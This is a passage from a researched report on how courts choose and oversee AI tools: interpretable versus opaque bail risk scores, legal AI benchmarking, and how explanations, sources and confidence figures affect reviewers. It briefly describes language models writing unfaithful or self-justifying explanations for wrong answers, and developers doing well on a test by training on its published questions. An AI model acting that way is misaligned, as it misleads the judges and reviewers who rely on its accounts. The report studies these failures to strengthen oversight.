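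The checker's overall score implies that only about 41% of its alarms were justified. Half of the brief excerpts contained a planted error, far more than a court would normally see, so a larger share of alarms would be false in practice. Most of the flagged citations a clerk investigated would be correct, and the clerk might start dismissing the alarms.

### Experiments with lawyers

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how many known errors practising lawyers find in AI-written work. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of research on legal AI, found few studies of any kind, each testing particular tools on a different task. The Los Angeles experiment is the closest, but its participants were students checking facts in a file.

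In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), Polish researchers came close to testing whether reviewers catch errors in AI-written text. They had an expert jury assess AI-written judgments in public procurement disputes. The judgments cited statutes that didn't exist and applied real provisions to irrelevant points, but they looked formally correct and read well, and the jurors at first had the impression that they were legally valid. The jurors found the faults when they examined the texts closely, as they had been asked to do. A judge who only skims a draft might miss them.

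A survey of 380 Indian law students, reported in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), suggests that people learn to check after encountering invented citations. Students who had encountered them several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. But causation could run the other way, since a student who never checks is unlikely to discover that a citation is fake.

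In a randomized trial at the University of Minnesota, about 100 law students summarized legal sources, applied them to a client's problem and revised a memo, some with AI and some without. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that students who used AI early did better later, even without it. This is encouraging for reviewers who fear losing their skills, but the result concerns the quality of the students' own work.

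Researchers outside law have already run the kind of experiment that is missing in law. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' greenhouse gas reports, and could accept each figure or flag it as wrong. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts student work with a deliberately wrong score and labeled the score as coming from either a person or an AI. The same design, using legal memos with a few false citations, would show whether lawyers check a colleague's draft more carefully than an AI's.

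## Choosing between a transparent model and an opaque one

A court can make a reviewer's job easier by buying an interpretable model, meaning one that people can read and repeat by hand. The usual objection, that such a model will be less accurate, is largely right for software that reads long documents, but most of the evidence contradicts it for risk scores, which use a short table of facts about a person. Even with document-reading software, a court can still make much of the system open to inspection.

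### Scoring a defendant by hand

A points score is usually a regression with its weights rounded to whole numbers. *Psychological AI* describes one such method, called select-regress-and-round, for predicting missed court dates. The developer selects a few facts, estimates by logistic regression how much each one raises the risk, and rounds the weights. The PSA's developers seem to have set its points in a similar way, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi.

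The weights in this example are invented. Dividing each by 0.3 and rounding gives the points.

| Fact about the defendant | Regression weight | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 0.62 | 2 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | 0.28 | 1 |
| Missed one earlier court date | 0.71 | 2 |
| Missed two or more | 1.18 | 4 |
| Has another case pending | 0.35 | 1 |

Daniel, an invented defendant, is 22, has missed one court date and has another case pending. He gets 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 points out of a possible 7. To turn points into a probability, suppose someone with no points has a 10% risk, which is −2.2 on the regression's log-odds scale. Five points add 5 × 0.3 = 1.5, giving −0.7, or a 33% risk. The unrounded weights would have given 37%, so rounding made the estimate less precise. A court would print the conversion as a small table, so nobody would have to calculate logarithms.

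If Daniel's lawyer shows that the missed date belongs to another man with the same name, anyone in the courtroom can check that Daniel's total falls to 3 and his risk to 21%.

Rule lists don't even need addition. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, produced this one from the records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. It predicts whether someone will reoffend within two years, and the first rule that fits decides:

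1. A man aged 18 to 20: yes.
2. Anyone aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences: yes.
3. Anyone with more than three prior offences: yes.
4. Everyone else: no.

If Daniel has two prior offences, the second rule applies and the prediction is yes.

### Accuracy on the same defendants

The Broward records also include scores from COMPAS, a commercial product, so researchers can compare it with simple models on the same people. Dressel and Farid (2018) did this alongside their experiment with members of the public. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* gives their results for COMPAS and a seven-factor model. Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018) gives the accuracy of a model that used only age and the number of previous convictions. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues,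 2020) later repeated the comparison with a five-factor model.

| Researchers | COMPAS | Simple model | Simple model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dressel and Farid | 65.4% | Regression, seven factors | 66.6% |
| Dressel and Farid | 65.4% | Regression, two factors | 67% |
| Angelino and colleagues | 66.0% | Short rule list | 66.5% |
| Lin and colleagues | 65% | Regression, five factors | 68% |

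About 48% of these defendants reoffended, so a model that always predicted "no" would be right about 52% of the time. All the models beat that by a similar amount. The half-point gap between the rule list and COMPAS is too small to be meaningful, because each one's accuracy varied by nearly two points between test portions. Farid told Route Fifty that the two-factor result was "kind of obvious", since young people with many convictions are high-risk.

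The comparison is a little unfair to COMPAS, a general product, because the researchers fitted the simple models to Broward defendants. But a court can also fit a simple model to its own records, and *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) suggests that models may be more accurate when developers train them separately for each place and keep them up to date. On data from Florida and Kentucky, it found several interpretable models that predicted as well as opaque ones and better than COMPAS or the PSA.

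Beating COMPAS with a transparent model shows only that COMPAS's secrecy doesn't make it more accurate. To test whether complexity improves accuracy, Angelino and colleagues trained eight other methods on the Broward data, including random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. They found no statistically significant differences in accuracy. However, they gave the other methods ages and prior offences already sorted into brackets, which left little detail for a complex model to use.

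Accuracy can also hide differences between models. Lin and colleagues added ten facts, such as employment and substance use, to models for two other groups of offenders. Accuracy hardly moved, because almost nobody's risk exceeded 50%, so the best guess for nearly everyone was that they would not reoffend. But the ranking of people by risk improved. In one group, the half that the fuller model ranked as riskiest contained 80% of those who went on to reoffend, compared with 74% for the LSI-R, a widely used risk tool. The fuller model was still a logistic regression, so a tool can use more information without becoming opaque.

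### Rudin's argument that a simple model usually exists

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should build interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. An explanation of an opaque model is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first, and it misleads people wherever the two differ.

Similar accuracy among different models is a reason to expect that an interpretable one exists. *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (2015) found that very different methods predict reoffending about equally well on a wide range of problems. The data must therefore allow a large set of nearly equal models. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. A larger and more varied set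 is more likely to include a simple model. For *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning*, researchers generated 350 nearly optimal regressions from six yes-or-no facts about the Broward defendants.

A good simple model is likely but not guaranteed to exist, and finding it can be hard. There are too many possible rule lists for any computer to try them all. Angelino and colleagues' program, CORELS, looks for the list with the lowest score, which is the list's error rate plus a penalty for each rule. With the penalty they used for Broward, an extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least half a percentage point to justify adding it. CORELS builds lists one rule at a time and calculates the lowest score that any completion of a partial list could reach. If that score is worse than the best list's so far, the program discards the partial list and all its possible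 completions. It usually found the best list within seconds and proved that it was the best within about ten minutes.

If the best short list isn't accurate enough, the proof shows a buyer that the developer didn't miss a better one, which makes a more complex model easier to justify. But the proof covers only the training data and the conditions the developer supplied.

Having many equally good models also creates a problem for individuals. When Angelino and colleagues trained CORELS on ten overlapping portions of the Broward data, they got two typical lists. One has an extra rule that predicts reoffending for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. If Daniel were 24, one list would label him high-risk and the other wouldn't, and the lists' overall accuracy gives no strong reason to prefer either. Opaque models can be just as arbitrary, but a defendant couldn't notice it.

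Simple models may do well at predicting crime because the data contain so little information. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that risk scores mostly use a few facts, such as age and criminal history, while machine learning gains most from images, audio and text, which have more complicated patterns. They say there is mixed evidence that machine learning predicts crime better than older methods. Tollenaar and van der Heijden (2019), in *Optimizing predictive performance of criminal recidivism models using registration data*, also saw no consensus on the best method.

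More inputs can even do harm when a model is trained to predict new arrests, because a fact such as the person's neighbourhood may mostly predict where police patrol. A complex model's higher score on arrest data could therefore partly reflect better prediction of police activity. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines this problem with 25,918 felony arrests from a US county. It compares how well simple and more complex models trained on rearrests predict actual offending, which the researchers simulated because nobody observes it.

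Some studies favour complex models. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts* reports that two machine-learning models, built from a national database of convicted offenders, outperform existing instruments. But the existing instruments may be old or badly fitted to the population, so a fair comparison would use a simple model trained on the same records.

### What boosted trees added in New York

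New York City's bail records provide stronger evidence for using a complex model. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Nobody can follow the sum by hand. In simulations, releasing people in order of predicted risk cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. "Crime" here mainly means missing court, the only risk that bail judges were supposed to consider under New York law.

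Those are gains over judges, who ranked defendants poorly. In the working paper that Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) circulated under the same title, judges released 48.5% of the people in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released missed court. Stricter judges jailed additional people from across the risk range instead of starting with the riskiest. Any reasonable formula would improve on that by being consistent. Even a model trained to imitate the judges did better than they did, apparently because it left out their case-to-case inconsistency. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) finds that decision trees using only a few cues can accurately reproduce judges' bail decisions, so imitating them may not take a complicated model either.

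To learn what the boosted trees themselves contributed, someone has to run a simpler model on the same cases. The working paper reports that their gain was 25% larger than the gain from logistic regression. Dividing the published figures by 1.25 gives a rough split:

| | Boosted trees | Logistic regression (implied) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer missed court dates, same jailing | 24.7% | 19.8% | 4.9 points |
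| Less jailing, same missed court dates | 41.9% | 33.5% | 8.4 points |

The simpler model would have achieved about four-fifths of the improvement. The remaining fifth, 8.4 points, would still mean roughly 3,400 fewer people in jail each year, since the data cover about 150,000 bail decisions a year and judges jailed about 26% of those defendants. That assumes judges would follow the model, and the bail studies in Wisconsin and the mid-Atlantic city give little reason to expect that they would.

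The two models' rankings differed most at the high-risk end. Their lists of the riskiest 1% of people had only 30.6% of names in common, while their lists of the riskiest quarter had 73% in common. Among people in only one model's top 1%, those flagged by the boosted trees missed court 54.4% of the time, compared with 40% for those flagged by the regression. The choice of model therefore matters more to a court that detains very few people.

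The 25% gap could be smaller or larger with a different interpretable model, so neither side should treat it as final. The regression was a standard one that simply added up its inputs, and a more carefully designed interpretable model might close some of the gap. But a regression with dozens of inputs is too long to work out in a courtroom, and a points score short enough to use there might fall further behind. In another set of bail records, *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) found that a score based only on age and earlier missed court dates performed almost identically to a random forest with 64 inputs. How much performance a simple model loses seems to depend on the data, which is a good reason for a court to measure the loss locally.

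### Why a rule list can't read a case file

A rule list needs its facts in columns. Broward's records had columns for age and prior offences, but nobody has prepared such a table from the 55 or so pages of a typical Los Angeles debt file. The date of the last payment could be in the complaint, a sworn declaration or a row of an account statement, and the wording varies. A rule that took whatever date followed the words "last payment" would miss many of these, and covering every variation would make the list long. The court therefore has to choose between a language model and a person to extract the facts.

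It can, however, limit the opaque model to reading documents. Suppose a language model extracts the date a debtor last paid, March 3, 2021, and the date the creditor sued, April 10, 2025. Ordinary software can then apply the four-year limit and calculate that the creditor sued 38 days late. If the model misread the first date, a reviewer can see which date it used and correct it. The Default Assistant works roughly this way, with a language model filling in the facts and a rule list as the final step.

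A court can publish the list of requirements with the legal authority for each one, and have the tool link every answer to its source in the file. It can also publish test results for the version in use, counting missed defects and false alarms separately for each requirement. People can then check whether the model chose the right date, which matters more to the debtor, even though they can't see why the model chose it. Splitting the task up might be less accurate than asking the model for a single overall answer, which the court can test by running both versions on the same closed files.

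Drafting and research are harder to divide into questions with right answers. Guha (2026) argues in *LegalBench2* that much legal work is better or worse rather than right or wrong, and that experts may reasonably disagree about which of two responses is better. The benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems, is meant to measure that kind of judgement. A buyer of a drafting tool could ask for error rates on citations, quotations and dates, then have several lawyers compare whole drafts without knowing which tool wrote them.

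### Legal AI's legibility problem

Buyers can rarely look up such results. *There is no free benchmark* (Guha, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) calls legal AI "illegible" because there is so little public information about how well commonly used products perform. By this definition, an opaque model with good public test results is more legible than a simple formula that nobody has tested.

The few published figures can be hard to interpret. Magesh and colleagues reported a 33% hallucination rate for a Thomson Reuters research tool, but the company replied that its internal tests showed an error rate of about 10%. Different test questions may explain the gap, but outsiders can't check because the company didn't publish the ones it used. Another vendor, Paxton AI, advertised accuracy above 94% on what it called a Stanford benchmark. The test asked whether one case had explicitly overruled another,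 and even programs that only check which words appear get nearly perfect scores.

Guha and colleagues trace the shortage to the people who could produce the tests:

| Who could run public tests | What they have | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors | Money and technical skill | They gain by choosing flattering tasks, and confidentiality can hide how clients use the product |
| Law firms | Real cases and real users | Good test results give them an edge over rivals, so they keep them private |
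| Academics | Independence and expertise | They lack money and access to products, and journals seldom reward a repeat test |
| Courts, bar associations and agencies | A duty to the public | They usually lack technical staff and funding |

The law itself adds to the cost of benchmarking. The right answer to an eviction question can vary by county and change from year to year, whereas whether an X-ray shows pneumonia doesn't depend on where the patient lives. Trained lawyers, who are expensive, usually have to mark the answers. In Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026), Guha says that "someone has to do the benchmarking", and that whoever does it has particular incentives and limits.

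Guha and colleagues propose different remedies for different budgets. A well-funded independent body could test products every year on private data, as the US standards agency NIST has done for facial recognition. With less money, a coordinator could form a consortium in which public bodies choose the tasks, academics design the tests, and law firms supply funding and expertise. A funder with very little money should pay for narrow tests of tools used by people who can't afford a lawyer.

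Their article, which the journal accepted in October 2025, makes an argument about incentives and presents no new data. Researchers have since tested more products, including the statute-search tools from Westlaw and Lexis. But the incentives haven't changed, and a court shouldn't wait for someone else to test the tool it wants to buy. Courts are unusual because they are public bodies that also use these tools and have plenty of real files. A court could have trained readers mark a few hundred closed cases, keep those files private and publish every vendor's results.

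### What openness costs and what it exposes

Keeping the test files private matters because developers can train on published questions, deliberately or by accident, and their systems may then do well from memory. A court that publishes its test may have to build a new one for the next purchase. It can reduce that work by releasing only a small sample and describing how it chose and marked the rest.

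People can also game the tool itself, but only through inputs they control. Daniel can't change his age, and the only way he can avoid adding to his record of missed hearings is to turn up, which is what the court wants. The COMPAS questionnaire is easier to game. According to Angelino and colleagues, a sample version asks how often the person has barely enough money to get by, and someone who knew the scoring could choose the answer that gives the lowest risk score. With debt files, publishing the requirements encourages creditors to include the right evidence. But publishing the exact instructions given to the language model might help creditors find wording that the model wrongly accepts, so a court has some reason to show those instructions only to auditors.

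The loss of trade secrets is a harder objection to transparency. A company that has to publish its formula can't easily stop rivals from copying it, so it has less reason to pay for developing and validating one. This is a weak argument for keeping a risk score secret when three rules can match it. Public or charitable funding can also replace the lost incentive, as the Arnold Foundation's PSA shows. The argument is stronger for language models, which cost far more to build and would be unreadable even if published. A court can let their internal numbers stay secret and still insist on the right to test the product and publish the results. Whether secrecy violates a defendant's right to due process is a separate issue.

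Openness also helps people find faulty inputs. COMPAS requires answers to more than 130 questions, and Angelino and colleagues note that many may be impossible to verify. Even the nine-factor PSA has been miscalculated in serious criminal cases, which led to a lawsuit. If each entry had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a nine-item form would contain at least one error about 9% of the time, and a 130-item form about 73% of the time. Many of those errors would barely affect the score, but a defendant who finds one in a COMPAS form can't work out whether it mattered. Daniel's lawyer, by contrast, can show that one wrong entry added two points.

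### A selection procedure

A court can turn all this into a purchasing rule that favours interpretable models without ruling out opaque ones:

1. Define the outcome, the cut-off and the relative harm of each type of error. Then set a minimum accuracy before any vendor presents results. The tool should at least beat the court's current practice and the trivial rule of giving everyone the same answer.
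2. Test all the candidates on the same past cases from this court, using cases that played no part in building them. For a risk score, include a short rule list, a points score and a logistic regression fitted to local records.
3. Reject any candidate that falls below the minimum, either overall or for a large group of the people it will affect.
4. Make the most readable remaining candidate the default choice.
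5. Accept an opaque candidate only if it beats the default by a margin set in advance, and only if the test is large enough to rule out luck.
6. Repeat the comparison when the vendor changes the model or the caseload changes.

The margin by which an opaque model must outperform a transparent one should reflect the extra work opacity will create for the court in audits and disputes, and the input errors it will leave undetected. For risk scores, the measure of performance should include ranking as well as plain accuracy, for the reason Lin and colleagues found. The selective labels problem also remains.

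A typical pilot has too few cases to rule out luck as the reason one model scored higher than another. Suppose an opaque model is right 2 percentage points more often than a rule list, and the two disagree in 15% of cases. With 1,000 test cases, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.4 to 4.4 points, so the opaque model might not be better. With 4,000 cases, it runs from about 0.8 to 3.2 points. A court that wanted to be confident of a gain of at least one point would need nearly 6,000 cases.

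Under this procedure, a court in Broward County would choose the rule list over COMPAS, because COMPAS shows no advantage that would justify its secrecy. A court in New York might well choose the boosted trees, provided that it first gave someone a fair chance to build a better interpretable model.

For reviewing debt files, the transparent alternative to a language model is a person with a checklist, so the model has to improve on that. In the Los Angeles experiment, the tool mostly prevented wrongful rejections and helped students catch only a few more defects. A court that mainly wants to spare creditors needless delay therefore has evidence that the tool helps, but a court that cares most about debtors needs a larger test to justify buying it.

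## Deciding what the reviewer is shown

After choosing a tool, a court has to decide what the reviewer sees. It can show the output alone or add written reasons, highlighted passages, links to the file or a confidence figure. Any of these additions might help the reviewer tell wrong outputs from right ones, which would raise the catch rate. Or it might only make every output more persuasive, so that reviewers correct fewer of the tool's errors but also wrongly change fewer of its correct answers.

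When the tool is usually right, reviewers who agree with it more often make fewer total errors. But a court that only wants agreement can get it with less effort by dropping the review, so the test of a display is whether it helps reviewers catch more of the tool's mistakes.

### Reasons persuade people whether or not they are right

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks. In two, participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive. In the third, they answered questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the participants (65% against 67% on the LSAT questions), so nobody could do well by simply deferring to it. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation with a confidence figure, and others also saw an explanation. One of the researchers wrote the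 LSAT explanations, drawing on a test-preparation book.

On all three tasks, people with the AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations added no significant improvement over the confidence figure. For the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For the book reviews, however, explanations improved performance when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could spot its mistakes unaided and learned to trust it less. Participants in the review tasks found out after each answer whether they were right, which court reviewers seldom do.

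Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated written reasons from sources. They asked 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions and showed them answers from an invented chatbot. Some answers came with a paragraph of reasons, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither. Because each question had only two possible answers, the published accuracy figures convert directly into the two rates that matter for review:

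| What people saw | Catch rate | False override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 21.8% | 32.8% |
| Answer and reasons | 17.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and sources | 31.8% | 26.6% |
| Answer, reasons and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% |

Reasons lowered both rates, which is what more agreement looks like. Sources without reasons raised the catch rate and lowered the false override rate.

Total errors can hide how many of the chatbot's mistakes people miss. If the chatbot were wrong 10% of the time, people who saw both reasons and sources would catch fewer of its mistakes than people who saw only sources, yet they would finish with fewer errors overall, about 26 per 100 questions compared with 31. Accepting every answer would leave 10 errors. These rates won't carry over to a court, because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so the differences between displays are more informative.

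Offering a second answer doesn't solve the problem. When Bansal and colleagues' AI had low confidence, explaining its two leading answers made people agree with it less often but did not make them significantly more accurate. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar approach on the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident. Showing people the model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation, raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right, but only 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, on those it got wrong.

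Most of these participants were members of the public, but professionals can have the same trouble. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations didn't help the clinicians recognize the bias. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports a finding that longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

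### Showing the model's calculation

An interpretable model is easier for a court to audit, but that doesn't mean a reviewer should see the whole calculation while deciding a case. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a simple regression. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some people could see how much the model added for each bathroom and square foot.

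In the New York version, the model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the calculation stayed closer to that inflated price than people who couldn't. People who saw a calculation with only two inputs could predict the model's price more easily, but they were no better at knowing when to ignore it.

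Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who could see the calculation were no longer worse at correcting the model's mistakes. In the fourth, some participants saw a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Their estimates were further from the inflated price, and hiding the calculation no longer made a significant difference.

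Judges who see the same nine factors every day might be less distracted than people paid a few dollars to price apartments. The warning is still easy enough to try, though it works only for oddities in the data, such as an unusual combination of age and record, and would miss a hospital stay that nobody entered.

### Summaries and highlighting

Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) tested two ways of helping people read a legal document in *Building a Better Lawyer*. They gave 206 US law students three real complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, and asked factual questions about each. The students saw a one-sentence summary written by a Thomson Reuters model, shading on the words in the complaint that had most influenced the summary, both, or neither.

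Students with only the highlighting took 941 seconds on average, 30% less than the 1,338 seconds unaided students took. The summary saved no time, and students with both aids were slower than students with highlighting alone. Average accuracy was between 85% and 88% in every group. Students with highlighting scrolled to the end of the complaints about as often as the others, so they probably didn't save time by stopping early.

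The highlighting could still have reduced accuracy a little. When Nielsen and colleagues compared the most and least accurate groups, their test could rule out only differences larger than about 7 points.

The experiment also didn't measure how often readers catch errors, because the students never saw a bad summary. Nielsen and colleagues used only the complaints whose summaries two attorneys had both judged ready to publish, 58 of 100. A reader can't tell from a summary alone that it has left out a claim, whereas highlighting keeps the rest of the text in view. This is a good reason to prefer highlighting, but someone would have to test it with faulty output.

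A longer summary might save time on a 300-page record, even though a one-sentence summary didn't save time on a complaint. The shading came from numbers inside an older model. A chatbot asked to pick out important passages would work differently, so a court shouldn't assume it would save the same 30%.

### Explanations that make an answer quicker to check

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it helps a person check the answer, ideally with much less work than finding it would take. In their example, finding a way through a maze can take a long search, but anyone can follow a path that a computer has drawn and see whether it crosses a wall. A list of the factors behind a risk score explains how the tool reached its number, but a reviewer can't use it to check whether the defendant will come to court.

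Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier experiments by whether the explanation allowed this kind of checking. It did in five tasks, and in each of them, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three, people working with the AI also did better than either alone when they had no explanations. The pattern supports the theory but doesn't prove it, because Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves and the five tasks differ from the rest in other ways.

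The Los Angeles experiment also fits the theory. Worledge and colleagues found the largest time savings, 30% to 34%, on the four requirements where a reader has to search many pages for a particular fact. Checking the chain of ownership takes more reasoning, and the 18% saving there was not statistically significant.

In an invented debt case, a creditor sued on June 2, 2025, and the law allows four years from the last payment. The complaint dates the last payment to August 14, 2021, which would make the suit timely. But the account statement on page 31 shows that it was made on May 14, 2021, so the creditor sued 19 days late. The tool has wrongly marked the deadline as met.

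Suppose the date of the last payment in a complaint doesn't match the account statement. The reviewer might be shown a fluent paragraph stating that the last payment fell within four years of the filing date, that the account records are consistent with the complaint, and that a sworn declaration supports them. These claims can seem already checked, and the reviewer can test them only by searching the file. If the screen instead quotes the date in the complaint and the payment entry in the statement, each with a link to its page, the reviewer can see the mismatch in seconds.

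But the tool has to quote the right passages. If it quotes only the complaint, the finding is still wrong, even though the quotation is genuine and the link works. One entry from the statement isn't enough either, because it can't rule out a later payment. Fok and Weld expect the same difficulty when someone has to decide which of three exits from a maze is closest. Seeing a path to one exit wouldn't help much, but seeing the shortest path to each would. For the debt file, the reviewer similarly needs to see the full payment history up to the date of the suit.

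#### Getting reviewers to open the evidence

People often don't follow links. Kim and colleagues' participants clicked on a source 22% to 28% of the time. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) instead put the evidence in the same window as the AI's answer. They asked 208 people to decide, for each of eight factual claims, whether to use an AI's verdict or do more research, and 64% opened both evidence documents for every claim. The two experiments differ in other ways, but the contrast is large enough that a court should put the page itself next to the finding.

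Written reasons reduced this reading. Without them, 83% of people opened all the evidence, compared with 55% to 57% in the two groups that had them. The extra reading didn't clearly help people catch wrong verdicts. They accepted 35.5% of wrong verdicts when they saw no reasons, 39.5% when the AI justified its verdict and 32.1% when it explained its uncertainty, and these differences were not statistically significant. With about 70 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. But it suggests that opening a document is a poor sign that a reviewer will notice what is wrong in it, so a court shouldn't measure careful review by clicks.

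### Whether a language model's reasons are its real reasons

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the output. A points-based score shown with its points is faithful because the score is calculated from those points. When a language model writes a paragraph explaining its output, that explanation may not be faithful. Worledge and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues showing that such explanations don't necessarily reflect the model's reasoning. The study is three years old, and it shows that the problem exists but not how often it occurs in the models that courts buy now.

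A model can easily justify a wrong answer. When preparing their study, Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT why each wrong answer was correct, and it gave reasons similar to those it gave when they simply asked the question. Three of the 12 explanations contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is roughly half. Participants relied less on the contradictory explanations, so reading the reasons can expose some errors, but the other nine explanations had no contradictions to notice.

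Fok and Weld think that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than being able to check the answer. If the account statement proves that the creditor sued late, it doesn't matter how the model found the statement. This is convincing for a date, but other people read a legal file later, and an appeal court may take a paragraph in it as the reason for the decision. If a clerk pasted that paragraph from the tool, it might describe neither how the model reached its answer nor what the judge thought. Judges should therefore write their own reasons, or adopt the tool's only after checking each statement against the file. The court can keep the original paragraph for auditors if it labels the text as the tool's output.

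A tool's stated reasons are also weak evidence that it ignored what it should have. A paragraph that never mentions a debtor's ethnicity doesn't show that the debtor's name had no influence. Worledge and colleagues' method of swapping names and comparing the results is better because it doesn't depend on the model's explanation. A court can use the same method to look for unfaithful reasons by rerunning closed files with a different law firm's name on the complaint, or with the documents in a different order. If the recommendation changes and the written reasons don't mention the firm or the order, they omit something that affected the result.

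### Confidence figures

Calibration means the same for a confidence figure as for a risk score: about 90% of the answers marked 90% should be correct. A court can check this on 100 closed files that trained readers have already marked and that the vendor hasn't used to build or adjust the tool. The court groups the answers by stated confidence and counts how many are right. These results are invented:

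| Stated confidence | Files | Right answers if calibrated | Right answers found | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 57 | 51 | 9 |
| 80% | 25 | 20 | 19 | 6 |
| 60% | 15 | 9 | 10 | 5 |

The tool is overconfident when its stated confidence is highest. It made nine errors in the 60 files marked 95%, when about three would be expected. A calibrated tool would make nine or more only about three times in 1,000. If reviewers skimmed these files, they would be skimming the files that contain nine of the tool's 20 errors.

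The bottom row shows much less because it covers only 15 files, so the tool's true accuracy at that level could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 88%. A hundred files can reveal serious overconfidence in the largest group, but checking the smaller groups takes several hundred.

People respond to an AI's confidence figures even when those figures are unrelated to accuracy. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, the AI was equally likely to be wrong whether its stated certainty was high or low, but participants accepted 62.6% of its high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of its low-certainty ones.

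A calibrated figure can be useless too. If 95% of files meet a requirement, a tool that marks every file "satisfied, 95% confident" is perfectly calibrated and never finds a defect. The court also has to check whether the tool reports lower confidence when it is wrong. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's confidence was distributed similarly for right and wrong answers. When they used confidence to choose between the model's answer and a person's, accuracy was 69.3%, barely above the model's own 68.9%. A vendor can recalibrate a tool so that the 95% in the table becomes 85%, but that doesn't show which of the answers given that figure are wrong.

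Bansal and colleagues recalibrated their AI's confidence figures before showing them, and people who saw them did well on all three tasks. This is mildly encouraging, but everyone in the main experiment who saw a recommendation also saw a confidence figure, so the recommendations alone may have produced the gain. An AI can also express uncertainty in words. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarizes research in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, although the effect depended on the wording.

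### What to show for each kind of tool

For a risk score, the reviewer can check the inputs even though nobody can check the prediction. The screen should show each input next to the court record it came from and flag unusual combinations. The reviewer may have to click to see the points for each factor, as long as both sides' lawyers can see them too. The court should withhold the score and the recommendation until the judge has looked at the case and noted a provisional decision. The apartment experiments support withholding them only indirectly, but it takes little effort. Before displaying a probability, the court should check its calibration on the defendants the court released, remembering that this check leaves out the people it detained.

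A filing checker should first show the reviewer the requirement and the relevant pages, with the key passages highlighted. It can show its "satisfied" or "not satisfied" mark and any confidence figure after the reviewer has answered. It is best to leave out a paragraph of reasons, or show it only if the reviewer clicks to see it. When the tool finds nothing to quote, it should list the pages it searched and show the closest passages it rejected, so the reviewer has somewhere to start.

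Withholding the mark may reduce the time the tool saves, since the Los Angeles students could see the recommendations from the start. A court with four minutes per file could limit withholding to defects that would bar the judgment entirely, such as a late suit.

A research tool should show the passage from each cited case beside the claim it is supposed to support, and the reviewer should read that passage before seeing the tool's summary of the case. For a motion, highlighting the original is a safer first choice than summarizing it. If the tool drafts rulings, the court should withhold the draft and its proposed outcome until the judge has read each side's papers and written down a tentative view. The tool should not display a confidence figure for the whole draft, because the court would have no set of known correct rulings to calibrate it against.

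## Organising the review by order, time and authority

A recommendation informs the reviewer and also sets a default. The reviewer can usually agree with one click, and can blame the tool if the decision turns out badly. A reviewer who disagrees may have to give a written reason and get a supervisor's approval, as in Allegheny County, and is then solely responsible for the result. Records from Kentucky suggest that such a default changes decisions even when judges need only two words to override it.

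### Kentucky's recommendation to release without money bail

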